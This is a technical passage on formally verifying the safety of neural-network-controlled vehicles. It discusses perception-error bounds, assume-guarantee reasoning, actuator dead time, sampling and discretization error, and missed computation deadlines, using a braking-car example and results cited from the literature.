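In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the extra inputs, so their generator produces exactly one image per state. They argue that inputs without physical meaning force the verifier to consider images no camera would take. In their tests, a GAN made the computed limits on the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times wider. With only one image per state, the proof omits changes in lighting at a fixed state, and an engineer would have to cover them with a separate allowance.

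### Matching commands instead of pixels

The image affects the car only through the command that the controller computes from it. Errors in the generated sky can be harmless, but a few wrong pixels at the edge of the obstacle may change the braking. For the induction, the engineer needs a bound q on the difference between the commands computed from the real and generated images. The bound must hold for every state in the tube and every condition the claim covers. Adding q to the actuation allowance then accounts for the generator's errors.

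When training their generator, Geng and colleagues gave more weight to pixels that influence the controller and added a term that penalizes differences in the command. They then ran the loop from 20 starting points, first with the simulator's camera and then with the generator, and measured the average gap between the two trajectories as a percentage of the state range. The table compares generators trained with and without the command term.

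| Task | Mean command error, without | With | Trajectory gap, without | With |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 0.038 | 0.014 | 0.46% | 0.80% |
| Mountain car | 0.248 | 0.018 | 3.05% | 0.07% |
| Pendulum | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Braking | 0.026 | 0.025 | 5.28% | 4.45% |

On the mountain car, the command term made the images slightly less accurate but cut the trajectory gap by a factor of more than 40. The benefit was small in the braking task, and the cart-pole gap grew, though it varied a lot between starts. All of these figures are averages, so they don't provide q. In the braking task, the "camera" image at each step was the recorded frame with the closest distance, so the 4.45 percent is a comparison with a library of frames.

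A generator trained this way is specific to one controller. When Geng and colleagues increased the weight of the command term from 0.1 to 100, the mountain car's image error grew about fivefold while its trajectories stayed accurate. They conclude that such a generator fits the controller rather than the camera. If the engineer later retrains the controller and it starts to rely on the obstacle's shadow instead of its outline, the command errors measured with the old controller no longer apply. The engineer has to measure them again and probably retrain the generator. Akinwande and colleagues fit their generator to images alone, which makes it easier to reuse, although its training frames came from drives by one controller.

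### Why a mean error of 0.384 m isn't a bound

For the color version of the benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues trained a perception network that estimates distance with a mean error of 0.384 m on 2,487 held-out frames. This mean does not establish a limit on the estimation error, even if it is doubled, because errors on individual frames can be larger.

But a mean error can hide rare large errors, just as a low test loss can. A network that is off by 0.085 m on 99 percent of frames and by 30 m on the other 1 percent, about 25 frames, would have the same mean error of 0.384 m.

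To see what a bound would require, let h be the distance the perception network computes from an image. By the triangle inequality,

|h(real image) − d| ≤ |h(generated image) − d| + |h(real image) − h(generated image)|

A verifier can bound the first term on the right over ranges of distances and sun heights, because the generator and the perception network are known functions. The second term involves the real camera, so bounding it requires measurements and an assumption about the images nobody has taken. A worst-case bound on this term is as hard to get as a bound on the plant model's error.

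The statistical alternative is to calibrate on the largest error in each drive. The 2,487 frames come from only 50 drives. If those drives were exchangeable with a new one, their largest error would bound the error throughout the new drive with about 98 percent probability. This bound would be more useful than the mean, but it would apply only to simulated drives in which the controller acts on the true state.

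A more accurate network may also be harder to verify. A larger network reduced the mean error from 0.384 m to 0.166 m, but within 10 GPU-hours the verifier could pass only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 with the smaller network.

### Working backward from safety

When no bound on perception error is available, an engineer can instead calculate how accurate perception has to be. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this with assume-guarantee reasoning, which splits the proof in two. The first part shows that the controller and the vehicle are safe whenever the estimates satisfy an assumption. The second shows that the camera and perception network always produce estimates that satisfy it. Together they imply that the whole system is safe.

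Their algorithm derives the assumption automatically:

1. Model the controller and the vehicle, and let the estimates take any value at every step.
2. Find every sequence of estimates that can lead to an unsafe state.
3. Forbid those sequences and allow all others.

The result is the weakest assumption that ensures safety, and no images are needed to compute it.

The algorithm was applied to an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the center line of a taxiway. In the simplest version, the model divides the aircraft's position into left, center and right, and its heading into left, straight and right, which makes nine combinations. If the aircraft is on the right and heading right, only a left turn keeps it on the taxiway. The controller turns left for exactly three of the nine estimates: on the right and heading right, on the right and heading straight, and in the center and heading right.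 In this case, the network may therefore be wrong about the position or the heading, as long as its estimate leads to a left turn.

The same kind of calculation works for the braking car. With the earlier allowances for the surrogate and the brakes, a car at the worst start in the cell, 30 m from the obstacle at 15.3 m/s, stops in time if the command never drops below 0.41. If the command falls by 0.01 for each meter that the distance reading is too long, and this still holds for large errors, the car stops in time even when every reading is up to 19 m too long. It also stops in time if the network misses the obstacle on any 12 frames, provided the command is at least 0.58 on all the others.

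These requirements are much looser than accuracy to within a meter on every frame, and they show which errors matter. The 25 bad frames in the earlier example would be harmless if they occurred on 25 different drives, but if they all occurred at the start of one stop, the car would go 1.25 s without braking and hit the obstacle.

The second half of the proof is still missing. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that a real camera and network satisfy the assumption, so they use a monitor that stops normal operation when the estimates violate the assumption. The monitor can check only the estimates, because the true state isn't available on board. This can work because the starting state and the vehicle model determine where each sequence of commands leads. The monitor therefore relies on the premises about the starting state and the model, and if the vehicle model is a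 surrogate, it has to allow for the surrogate's error.

A monitor also makes the system less useful. For both tested networks, the probability of a violation approached 1 as taxiing time increased, though more slowly for the more accurate network. The vehicle needs a safe response to each violation, such as handing control to a pilot.

Miao and colleagues correct the estimates instead of stopping the vehicle. They train a model that takes an estimate and returns a set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. They prove that this keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state. In their simulations, the method made 33 of the 45 unsafe combinations safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8 percent on average. In the other 12, the set had failed to contain the true state. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 percent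 of the time.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) points out that assume-guarantee proofs do not quantify the risk when the assumption fails. It replaces the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate in each true state, and then computes the probability that the whole system is safe. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses the same kind of model.

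Such a table can badly underestimate the risk if errors persist from one frame to the next. Suppose the network misses the obstacle on 1 percent of frames in every state. If the misses are independent, the probability of more than 12 misses in one stop is less than one in a billion. But if they happen because a low sun shines into the lens, they will probably come one after another, and more than 12 in one stop is quite likely on any drive toward the sun.

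## Actuators and the input the plant receives

The actuation premise limits the difference between the command u that the controller issues and the input b that the brakes apply. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with a hand-designed controller on a full-size truck. A proof that neglected the difference between u and b showed that the controller would keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and it did so in simulation. On the real truck, the braking system behaved in ways the model left out, and the truck violated its safety limit when the vehicle ahead braked hard. Alan and colleagues then estimated the size of the discrepancy from the experiments and redesigned the controller to allow for it. The new controller met the safety requirement on the truck too.

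### How the applied input departs from the command

Real actuators respond with a lag and have dead zones, backlash, rate limits and hysteresis, according to the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025). The table gives a simple model of each of these effects and of saturation, dead time, wear and failure. Commands and applied inputs both range from 0 to 1, and b_k is the applied input at step k.

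| Behavior | Applied input b_k | Does a bounded input error cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saturation | u_k, but never more than b_max | Yes, an error of at most 1 − b_max |
| Dead zone | 0 if u_k is below z, otherwise u_k − z | Yes, at most z |
| Hysteresis (backlash) | b_{k−1} if that is within h of u_k, otherwise the nearest value that is | Yes, at most h |
| Wear | (1 − w) u_k | Yes, at most w |
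| Dead time | u_{k−n} | Only if commands change slowly; otherwise the state needs the last n commands |
| Lag | b_{k−1} + a (u_k − b_{k−1}), with a between 0 and 1 | Only if commands change slowly; otherwise the state needs b_{k−1} |
| Rate limit | b_{k−1} moved toward u_k by at most r | Only if commands change slowly; otherwise the state needs b_{k−1} |
| Failure | 0, or stuck at some value | No |

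Some actuators with memory don't need a larger state vector. With backlash, which is play in a mechanical linkage, the applied input depends on earlier commands but never differs from the current one by more than h, so an allowance of ±h on the command is enough. With dead time, lag or a rate limit, the difference can be as large as the biggest sudden change in the command.

Saturation is the easiest of these to build into a proof, because the designer can limit the controller's commands to what the actuator can deliver. Hu and colleagues do this by passing the controller's output through a function that flattens out at the actuator's limits. Their stability proof still assumes that the plant receives each command immediately and in full.

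### A dead time of 0.14 seconds

The hydraulic unit on Lützow and colleagues' brake bench has a dead time of 0.14 s, meaning that the pressure starts to respond 0.14 s after the command changes. Suppose, for illustration, that the braking car had this unit. The two systems are unrelated, since the car's equations come from a benchmark and the dead time comes from real hardware.

If the brakes acted instantly, a car braking fully from 20 m/s would stop in 20² / (2 × 7.93) = 25.2 m. With the dead time, the car first decelerates at only 2.53 m/s² for 0.14 s, covering 2.8 m and slowing to 19.65 m/s. It then needs another 24.3 m to stop, for a total of 27.1 m, 1.9 m more than with instant brakes. The increase is less than the 2.8 m covered during the dead time because the car is slightly slower when the brakes engage.

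At 30 m/s, the dead time adds about 2.8 m to the stopping distance, which is enough to make some safe starts unsafe. With instant brakes, a car that starts 58 m from the obstacle at this speed can just stop in time. It needs 56.7 m, or 57.5 m by the benchmark's equations, which hold the speed constant during each step. With the dead time, it needs at least 59.6 m and hits the obstacle, although a proof that assumes instant brakes could have certified it as safe.

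To represent the dead time, the engineer adds the last three commands to the state. Call them m1, m2 and m3, from newest to oldest. At each step they move along a chain:

next m1 = u

next m2 = m1

next m3 = m2

The dead time is 2.8 control steps of 0.05 s. During any step, the brakes therefore follow m3 for the first 0.04 s and m2 for the last 0.01 s. The average applied input is

b = 0.8 m3 + 0.2 m2

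and b replaces u in the equation for speed. The state now has five numbers instead of two, and this model reproduces the extra 1.9 m.

Rounding the dead time to whole steps is simpler but less accurate. Two steps give an increase of only 1.4 m, which is unsafe, and three steps give 2.0 m. Rounding up isn't always safe, because a model with too long a dead time keeps the brakes on longer than the real car does when the controller releases them. Lützow and colleagues round 0.14 s down to nine steps of 0.015 s, or 0.135 s. Their calibrated uncertainty can cover the difference, since the reachable sets must contain the recorded pressures. Their chain stores pressures instead of commands, because in their model the unit corrects its pressure according to the error nine steps earlier.

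The start premise must also cover commands already in the chain. *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control* (Molnar, Alan and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point for continuous time. Its theorem requires the vehicle to be safe throughout the first dead time, not just at its start, because no new command can affect that period. For the earlier cell of starts near 30 m and 15 m/s, the margin with all allowances was 5.5 m. The dead time reduces it to 4.3 m if the brakes were off at the start and the command limits stay the same.

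### Why not treat the delay as an error?

Keeping the two-number state and enlarging the actuation allowance A is more conservative than using the chain, in which the brakes are late only once. When the command jumps from 0 to 1, the brakes still apply 0, so A has to include an error of −1. The verifier lets the error take any value in A at every step, so the tube then includes a car that starts at 20 m/s and rolls for 79 m without ever braking.

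A controller that changes its command gradually avoids this problem. If u changes by at most 0.01 per step, the dead time causes an error of at most 0.028, which is within the earlier allowance of ±0.05. But if a neural controller detects an obstacle late, u may well jump from 0 to 1.

Molnar and colleagues compared the options in simulation for a truck with a delay of 0.5 s. A controller designed without the delay violated the safe distance when the vehicle ahead made an emergency stop. Another controller used the stored commands to predict the truck's state 0.5 s ahead, acted on the prediction, and kept a safe distance. It also did better than a design that treated the delay as a disturbance. The prediction depends on what the vehicle ahead does in the next half second, so the researchers treat prediction errors as a disturbance.

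The same approach works in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a proof that a delayed decision problem becomes an ordinary one when the state also includes the commands sent during the delay. If the delay varies, the state has to include enough past commands to cover the longest delay.

### Training on commands or on measured forces

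The size of the actuation allowance depends on the surrogate's training inputs. A surrogate trained on commands already includes the brakes as they behaved in the logs. One trained on measured braking forces has learned only how the car responds to them, so the proof needs a separate model of everything between the command and the force.

A surrogate trained on commands can still get the dead time wrong. Suppose its inputs are d, v and the current u. In gentle driving, u hardly changes in 0.14 s, so the surrogate's predictions match the logs. In a sudden full stop, it predicts that the car loses 0.40 m/s in the first step, but the car loses only 0.13 m/s. The 0.27 m/s error is more than 13 times the one-step allowance. The engineer can either enlarge E to include this error or give the network earlier commands as inputs, which adds state variables to the verification problem.

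This history must be at least as long as the dead time. The hydraulic network of Lützow and colleagues receives ten past commands, which cover 0.15 s, barely enough for a dead time of 0.14 s. If the supplier replaced the unit with one whose dead time is 0.20 s, the command responsible for the current change in pressure would no longer be among the network's inputs. Retraining on new data wouldn't fix this unless the engineer also lengthened the history.

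Replacing the actuator is easier if the surrogate was trained on forces, because the engineer can keep the surrogate and change only the actuator model. The friction model on the brake bench, for example, computes torque from measured pressure, so in principle it should remain valid after a change inside the hydraulic unit. The bench data are less clear. After the controller gain was doubled, the updated limits on the pressure response and the torque reading both rose. The faster build-up of pressure may have affected the friction, or the linear program may have assigned some of the error to the torque reading. If the engineer knows in advance which hydraulic units the car may have, Lützow and colleagues suggest letting the delay range over a set that includes every unit's delay, so that one reachability analysis covers all the variants.

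Driving the actuator harder than in training is a problem for both kinds of surrogate. If the logs contain no command above 0.7, a surrogate trained on commands has no data on full braking, where the brakes may saturate. A surrogate trained on forces has the same gap for forces missing from its training data, and the actuator model needs its own domain of validity. In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) trained an actuator network for a robot that plays a tabletop game. They recorded the motors at commanded speeds of up to 0.7 m/s and limited the game-playing controller to 0.4 m/s along each axis, which keeps its commands inside the recorded range.

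Force measurements also have gaps. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, measured a robot motor's torque on a test stand, but only at steady speeds, so the data contain no sudden changes. The motor shaft also broke repeatedly at braking torques above about 7 to 8 N·m, so the team kept braking torque below 6 N·m. A model trained on these data predicted the motor's position with a mean error of 14.2 milliradians on a new recording, while a network fitted to commands and the resulting motion had an error of 7.5 milliradians. The team warns that the missing high-torque data probably made the test-stand model look worse.

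### Learned controllers on real hardware

Kovalev and colleagues also tested how much the actuator model matters for a walking robot. They trained two controllers in simulation with the same rewards and settings. One simulation used default values for the motors' inertia, friction and damping, and the other used values fitted to the motors' recorded motion. They then ran each controller on the real robot for ten walks of 7 s each.

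| Actuator model in training | Distance walked | Rotation away from the initial heading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 1.12 ± 0.13 m | 109 ± 14° |
| Fitted | 1.64 ± 0.08 m | 27 ± 6° |

The difference is large compared with the variation between runs. But there was only one controller of each kind, so luck in training may account for some of the difference. The default values are also a weak baseline.

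Ramachandran and colleagues found that controllers trained with idealized motors failed immediately on their robot, even when training randomly varied the simulator's physical parameters. Controllers trained with the actuator network worked without further tuning. In a simulated test in *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a 400 ms delay cut a robot arm's success rate from 97 percent to 1 percent. Waiting for the arm to settle before choosing the next movement solved the problem, but a controller can't wait like this while braking a car.

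An unmodeled actuator doesn't always make a controller less safe. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) raced a small-scale car for 20 laps with each of two learned controllers, one trained with a model of the lag in the steering and drive and one trained without it. The controller trained without the lag model steered too late and averaged 6.79 s per lap, against 5.77 s for the other, but its off-track error, which combines how far and how long the car was outside the track, was about half as large. The robotic fish in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) swam successfully even though its controller had trained on a modeled motor with no delay and the real motor had a delay of about 14 ms.

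Engineers can also change the actuator to match the model. Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, added a low-level controller to each joint of a robot arm to make the motor respond like the idealized one in the simulator. In five figure-eight trials with each controller, the arm's mean deviation from the simulated path was 1.3 mm with this controller and 37 mm with the factory one. This would allow a smaller A in a proof, but the engineer would need a bound on the deviation, not just its mean. The method works only within the limits of the motor's response speed and force. It couldn't remove the dead time of the car's brakes, because no controller can make the pressure respond before the command arrives.

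### Failed brakes

If the brakes fail completely, b is 0 whatever the controller commands. An allowance that covers this has to include the case where the car rolls for 79 m, so the verifier could certify very few starts. A surrogate proof therefore normally excludes brake failure, and the operational claim has to be that the car stops in time provided that the brakes work to within the stated allowance. Estimating how often they don't requires reliability data on the hardware.

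The engineer also has to decide how much wear counts as failure. If A allows for a 10 percent loss of braking force, the proof does not cover a car with a 15 percent loss, even though its driver may notice nothing. An onboard program can check for this by comparing the measured drop in speed with the drop the model predicts from the stored commands. The program must also include the delay chain, or it would report a fault at the start of every hard stop. The check is best done during ordinary braking, since a fault discovered in an emergency stop leaves little time to respond.

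A proof can cover partial failures. Suppose the car loses one of its two brake circuits, which halves the braking force. Full braking from 20 m/s then takes 38 m instead of 25 m, not counting the dead time. The verifier can treat the car with one circuit as a second version of the plant and allow a switch to it at any step. Fewer starting states will pass, but for those that do, the safety claim can include the loss of one circuit.

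## Sampling, timing and behavior between samples

Most neural surrogates map one sample to the next and don't predict what happens in between. The first six premises of the argument therefore imply only that the plant is inside the tube at the sample times, which are 0.05 s apart for the braking car. The seventh premise has to cover the intervals between samples.

Suppose a machine part vibrates at 10 Hz, with position sin(20πt), and an engineer records its position every 0.1 s, starting at time zero. Exactly one cycle passes between recordings, so every recorded position is zero even though the part swings between −1 and 1. A network that always predicts zero perfectly fits these data and any test data recorded the same way. If positions beyond ±0.5 are unsafe, a verifier will prove that the network is safe, but the real part is at an unsafe position two-thirds of the time.

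The verification is correct, and the one-step error is zero. More recordings at the same rate wouldn't reveal the problem, but recordings every 0.09 s would. This is a good reason to log data faster than the controller runs, or at irregular intervals.

Methods commonly check safety only at the sample times. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that discrete-time designs guarantee safety only at the instants when the controller updates, and that the system may be unsafe while the controller holds a command. Wei and Liu define safety as a condition on successive samples. Zhang and colleagues use a differential equation for the plant, but compute reachable sets at chosen time points and check only those sets against the unsafe states.

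Checking safety only at discrete instants can miss a collision between them. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) studies ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and describes an earlier analysis of it as "not totally sound" because it covered only discrete instants. In the paper's example, the two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, the controller acts once per second, and a collision means coming within 500 feet. Flying head-on, the aircraft close 1,300 feet each second, so they could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between two checks a second apart.

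### A limit on the rate of change

The simplest fix is to assume the state changes at a rate of at most M. If T is the sampling period, every moment is within T/2 of some sample, so the state is always within MT/2 of its value at the nearest sample. For a drone that flies at up to 20 m/s and is sampled every 0.05 s, this distance is 20 × 0.025 = 0.5 m. The engineer enlarges every obstacle by 0.5 m on all sides and checks the samples against the enlarged obstacles. Even a thin wall is then over 1 m thick, so the drone can't cross it between samples.

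Using the samples on both sides of the gap gives a tighter bound. Let d1 and d2 be the distances to the wall at two successive samples. At time t after the first, the distance is at least d1 − Mt and also at least d2 − M(T − t). The larger of these two limits is lowest where they are equal, so

distance between samples ≥ (d1 + d2)/2 − MT/2

If the drone is 10 m away at both samples, it may have come as close as 9.5 m between them. If it went from 10 m to 9 m, it used its full speed the whole way, so it can't have come closer than 9 m. Zhang and colleagues use the same formula, with a Lipschitz constant in place of M, to bound a system's behavior between two starting states.

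Some controllers enforce a similar margin while they run. A control barrier function is positive at safe states, and the controller chooses commands that keep it from falling too fast. *Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment* (2024) gives a version for sampled systems that tightens this condition by lδT, where δ is the fastest rate at which the state can change and l limits how much the condition can change per unit of movement. Such margins can be too conservative. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) derive less conservative conditions in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*. In simulation, these conditions let a vehicle avoid obstacles and a spacecraft turn to a new attitude where existing methods failed.

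When the plant has no equations, the engineer has to get M another way. If the state includes speed, the tube limits how fast the distance can change, except for any speed the plant gains between samples. Physical limits such as tire grip or a motor's maximum torque can bound that gain. A faster sensor shortens the gaps between samples but doesn't remove them, so the engineer still has to rely on a physical limit.

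The samples alone aren't enough to determine M. The vibrating part's recorded values have a slope of zero, but its true rate of change reaches about 63 per second. With that rate as M, sampling every 0.1 s guarantees only that the part stays within 3.1 of zero, which is correct but too loose to be useful. To keep the bound within 0.1, the engineer would have to sample about every 3 ms.

The surrogate can't provide M either. Wei and Liu assume a limit on their network's output, which bounds how far the surrogate moves in one step, but the plant could take a much longer path between the same two samples. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) learns a safety certificate from a finite number of sampled trajectories, with a probabilistic guarantee for new trajectories, and bounds the difference in safety between the samples and the complete trajectories.

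### Tubes that cover the whole interval

If the plant's differential equation is known, a verifier can enclose every state the plant passes through during a control period. Clavière and colleagues do this for ACAS Xu, using a model with a zero-order hold, which keeps the command constant until the next update. Within each period, the verifier therefore only has to handle an ordinary differential equation with a fixed input. It can check the whole enclosure against the collision zone, so it needs no separate margin for behavior between samples.

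Sampling faster also narrows the gaps, but it makes the proof longer. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) considers an aircraft that steers along a taxiway at 5 m/s using camera images. Earlier work had assumed one steering decision per second. A higher rate usually improves steering, but here it shrank the region that verifiers could prove safe, because each step adds over-approximation.

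ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues instead model a controller that acts continuously. In each cell of the state space, they replace the neural network with a linear function plus an uncertainty that covers the difference. A reachability tool then computes where the aircraft can go. They also check that, throughout the time step, the aircraft stays within the region where the linear function is valid, and they enlarge the region if it doesn't. But a digital controller holds each command for a while, so a proof about continuous control must account for the hold before it applies to a real aircraft.

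### Discretization error in the braking car

The benchmark's update for distance, next d = d − 0.05 v, treats the speed as constant during each step. A real car slows down during the step. At full braking it loses 7.93 m/s every second, so the update overstates its travel by

½ × 7.93 × 0.05² = 0.0099 m

or about 1 cm per step. This is a discretization error, the difference between continuous motion and a step-by-step approximation of it. Over a full stop from 30 m/s it adds up to about 0.75 m, which explains why the benchmark's car needs 57.5 m when the continuous equations give 56.7 m.

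Here the error happens to be on the safe side, since the modeled car stops closer to the obstacle than the real one would. An equally reasonable update uses the speed at the end of the step instead of the start, and the modeled car then stops after 56.0 m. With this update, a verifier could certify a start 56.4 m from the obstacle, although the car would hit it in continuous time. The original update errs on the unsafe side when a car speeds up. At 2 m/s², it understates the distance covered by 0.25 cm per step, or 0.25 m over five seconds.

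By the same reasoning, if the rate of change itself changes by at most A per second, one step of this kind is off by at most AT²/2. Halving T cuts the error per step to a quarter but doubles the number of steps, so if the errors simply add up, their total is halved.

Not every surrogate has this error. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists exact discretization, numerical integration and system identification among the possible sources of a one-step model. A network trained on the real car's recorded distances learns the true travel per step, so it has no discretization error at the samples, but it also lacks the accidental safety margin. A network trained on data from the benchmark's equations has the same 1 cm error as those equations, which is as large as the entire one-step distance allowance used earlier.

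*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) accounts for both discretization error and network approximation error. It replaces known or sampled continuous dynamics with forward Euler steps, like the benchmark's, and trains networks to represent them. It then bounds the two errors separately and tightens the safety conditions enough to cover both. The conclusion applies to the continuous system if both bounds hold throughout the operating domain.

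### Learned differential equations

An engineer who has no equations for the plant can train a network to output the state's rate of change and treat the network as a differential equation. Shen and Chou's tubes, for example, cover a learned model's motion over whole time intervals. Such a tube contains the plant's motion only if the learned rate is within a stated error of the true rate at every moment, including between samples, when no measurements are taken.

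Training can make this worse. According to *Combining Physics and Deep Learning to learn Continuous-Time Dynamics Models* (2021), continuous-time models usually use a fixed integration step, which is convenient because digital sensors record at a fixed rate. If training uses Euler steps, the network can learn a wrong rate of change that compensates for the discretization error.

Suppose an engineer trains a learned equation this way on recordings of the real braking car. To reproduce the recorded distances with Euler steps, the network has to learn a closing speed about 0.2 m/s below the true speed during full braking. Its predictions at the samples are correct. But a continuous-time verifier integrates the learned rate accurately instead of in Euler steps, so it predicts that a car braking fully from 20 m/s will stop about 0.5 m short of where it really does.

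Farenga and Manzoni (2026), in *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*, observed this effect in several simulated systems. They trained networks with Euler steps and then integrated the learned equations with other step sizes and more accurate methods. The models were accurate only with the step size and method used in training. Smaller steps, which should reduce the error, increased it. On a rotating rigid body, which conserves energy, the predicted energy had fallen by about 15 percent by the end of the test. On a standard chaotic system, training with larger steps turned an unstable equilibrium into a stable one, and the predicted motion settled there. A verifier that used one of these models could compute a tube that leaves out motion of the real system.

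Their alternative, velocity matching, draws a straight line between two successive observations and trains the network to output the line's slope at random points along it. The resulting models had up to ten times less error on test trajectories and worked with other step sizes. But the reported errors are averages, and the learned rates were most accurate near the training data, so the engineer still needs a worst-case bound.

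*Learning continuous models for continuous physics* (2022) proposes a check that any learned differential equation should pass. The check integrates the model with a range of step sizes above and below the training step and examines how the error changes on each validation trajectory. If the model fails on any trajectory, the procedure trains a new model with a more accurate integration method. The check would catch the faulty equation for the braking car but not the one for the vibrating part, because a rate of zero fits the vibrating part's recordings at every step size. Velocity matching would also learn a rate of zero there, since a straight line between two samples of zero has zero slope.

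### Computation delay, jitter and mismatched clocks

The induction assumes that the controller reads the state at a sample and that the resulting command acts for exactly one period. Computing the command takes time, however. Clavière and colleagues assume only that it takes less than one period, and they apply each command at the start of the next one. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, call this logical execution time. It keeps the delay constant as long as every computation finishes within its period. The proof then needs the previous command as an extra state variable, as it did for actuator dead time. A delay of one period adds about 0.7 m to the car's stopping distance from 20 m/s.

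Applying each command as soon as it is ready reduces the average delay but makes the delay vary. If the computation takes between 0.01 and 0.03 s, the old command acts for between 20 and 60 percent of the period. When the controller goes from no braking to full braking, the average braking input in that period can be from 0.4 to 0.8, and the verification has to cover the whole range.

*Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) verifies neural controllers under both time delay and uncertainty about the plant. As its title suggests, it seeks certificates that don't depend on the length of the delay. The braking car can't have such a certificate, because it will hit the obstacle if the brakes come on late enough. A safety proof for the car therefore needs an explicit limit on the delay.

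Jitter is variation in timing. If a period lasts 55 ms instead of 50, a car at 20 m/s travels 0.1 m farther than the surrogate predicts, ten times the earlier one-step allowance. The engineer can include this difference in the error set E or make the sampling clock more regular. Uneven timing in the training logs causes a similar error if the software that prepares the data treats the samples as evenly spaced.

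When sensors are not synchronized, the software combines readings from different moments. At 20 m/s, a distance reading that is 40 ms older than the speed reading is 0.8 m too long. If the time stamps are reliable, the software can correct most of this error by subtracting the distance traveled since the older reading. Otherwise, the sensing allowance has to include the error. Gaukler's *Safety Verification of Real-Time Control Systems with Flexible Timing* develops methods that give each sensor and actuator its own timing uncertainty and determine how much deviation the control loop can tolerate.

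A controller may also run at a different rate from the surrogate. If the controller updates every 0.1 s and the surrogate predicts 0.05 s ahead, the verifier can apply the surrogate twice with the same command and check safety after each step. *On Sampling Time and Invariance* (2025) uses invariant sets for commands held over several model steps to analyze constraints when the control rate varies.

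A controller that updates faster than the surrogate steps is harder to handle. With updates every 0.025 s, two commands act during each surrogate step, but the surrogate accepts only one. Averaging the two commands is exact for the car's speed equation while the car is moving, because that equation is linear in u, but it may be wrong for a general network. Shortening the surrogate's step is also risky. Wei and Liu write their surrogate as next x = x + f(x, u) dt, which appears to work for any dt, but the results of Farenga and Manzoni suggest that a network trained this way may be accurate only at the step it was trained on.

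### Missed deadlines

Sometimes the computation doesn't finish within the period. Xu and colleagues explain that caches, pipelines and memory hierarchies make execution times vary widely, with rare but very long delays. The upper limit is hard to find, and designing for a cautious estimate of it wastes computing power on delays that almost never happen.

Engineers can instead allow some missed deadlines but limit their pattern. Such a limit is called a weakly-hard constraint. Examples are "at least two of any three computations finish on time" and "never more than one miss in a row". *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) points out that the timing guarantees available for computing platforms do not match the analysis available for the controllers that run on them. One earlier analysis, for example, applied only to limits on consecutive misses.

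The effect of a miss depends on which command the actuator receives instead, usually either the last command or zero. For the braking car, zero releases the brake, so one miss at 20 m/s adds about 0.7 m to the stopping distance. If the actuator holds the last command and the command wasn't going to change, the miss has no effect.

Hobbs, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Embedded Controllers under Implementation Platform Timing Uncertainties*, bound how far missed deadlines can push a system from the path it would follow without any. Their most precise method works as follows:

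1. Keep count of how many deadlines in a row the controller has just missed.
2. For each count, determine how the state and command change after a hit and, if the constraint allows another one, after a miss.
3. Follow every permitted pattern of hits and misses for a short run of steps.
4. Draw a box around the resulting states for each count, and start the next run from those boxes.
5. At each step, measure the largest distance from the path without misses. The largest of these distances is the bound.

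In one example, a model race car updates its steering every 20 ms and starts 0.1 m from the line it should follow. When the controller misses a deadline, the steering command becomes zero. The designer requires the car to stay within 0.01 m of the path it would take with no misses. With at most one miss in a row, the bound on its deviation from that path is 0.0070 m, so the car meets the requirement. With up to two in a row, the bound rises to 0.0169 m, and the method can no longer guarantee that the car meets the requirement.

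The car is stable in both cases, which means it eventually settles on the line. We can't tell from this whether it swerves too far on the way, or from the figure of 0.0169 m, which is only an upper bound.

Following exact patterns of hits and misses for many steps makes the bound much tighter. For the same car, a simpler method that encloses both a hit and a miss in one uncertain model at every step gave a bound that had grown to 887 after 150 steps. Another method keeps count of the misses but draws new boxes after every step, and its bound also kept growing. The precise method followed patterns for 16 steps before drawing boxes. With no two misses in a row, there are 2,584 patterns of that length, but about 10³¹ over 150 steps, which is too many to check one by one.

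The bound of 0.0070 m applies to a linear approximation of the car, and only at the samples. At the model's speed of 6.5 m/s, a 2.6-degree difference in heading between the car's path and the miss-free path could move them about 3 mm farther apart in half a control period, which would use up the remaining margin. A complete proof would have to bound the movement between samples and the error of the linear approximation.

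Hobbs and colleagues also compared ways of handling misses. With up to two misses in a row, holding the last command gave the lowest bound for the model car from all 100 starting states they tried. For an electric steering system, sending zero gave the lowest bound from all 100, and holding tied it from 95. The better choice depends on the plant, so the engineer must analyze the strategy that the deployed software uses.

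The same bookkeeping works in a surrogate proof. The verifier keeps a separate tube for each number of consecutive misses and includes the last command in the state. It applies the controller's new command after a hit and the held or zero command after a miss. Every step still includes the usual allowances for model, sensor and actuator errors.

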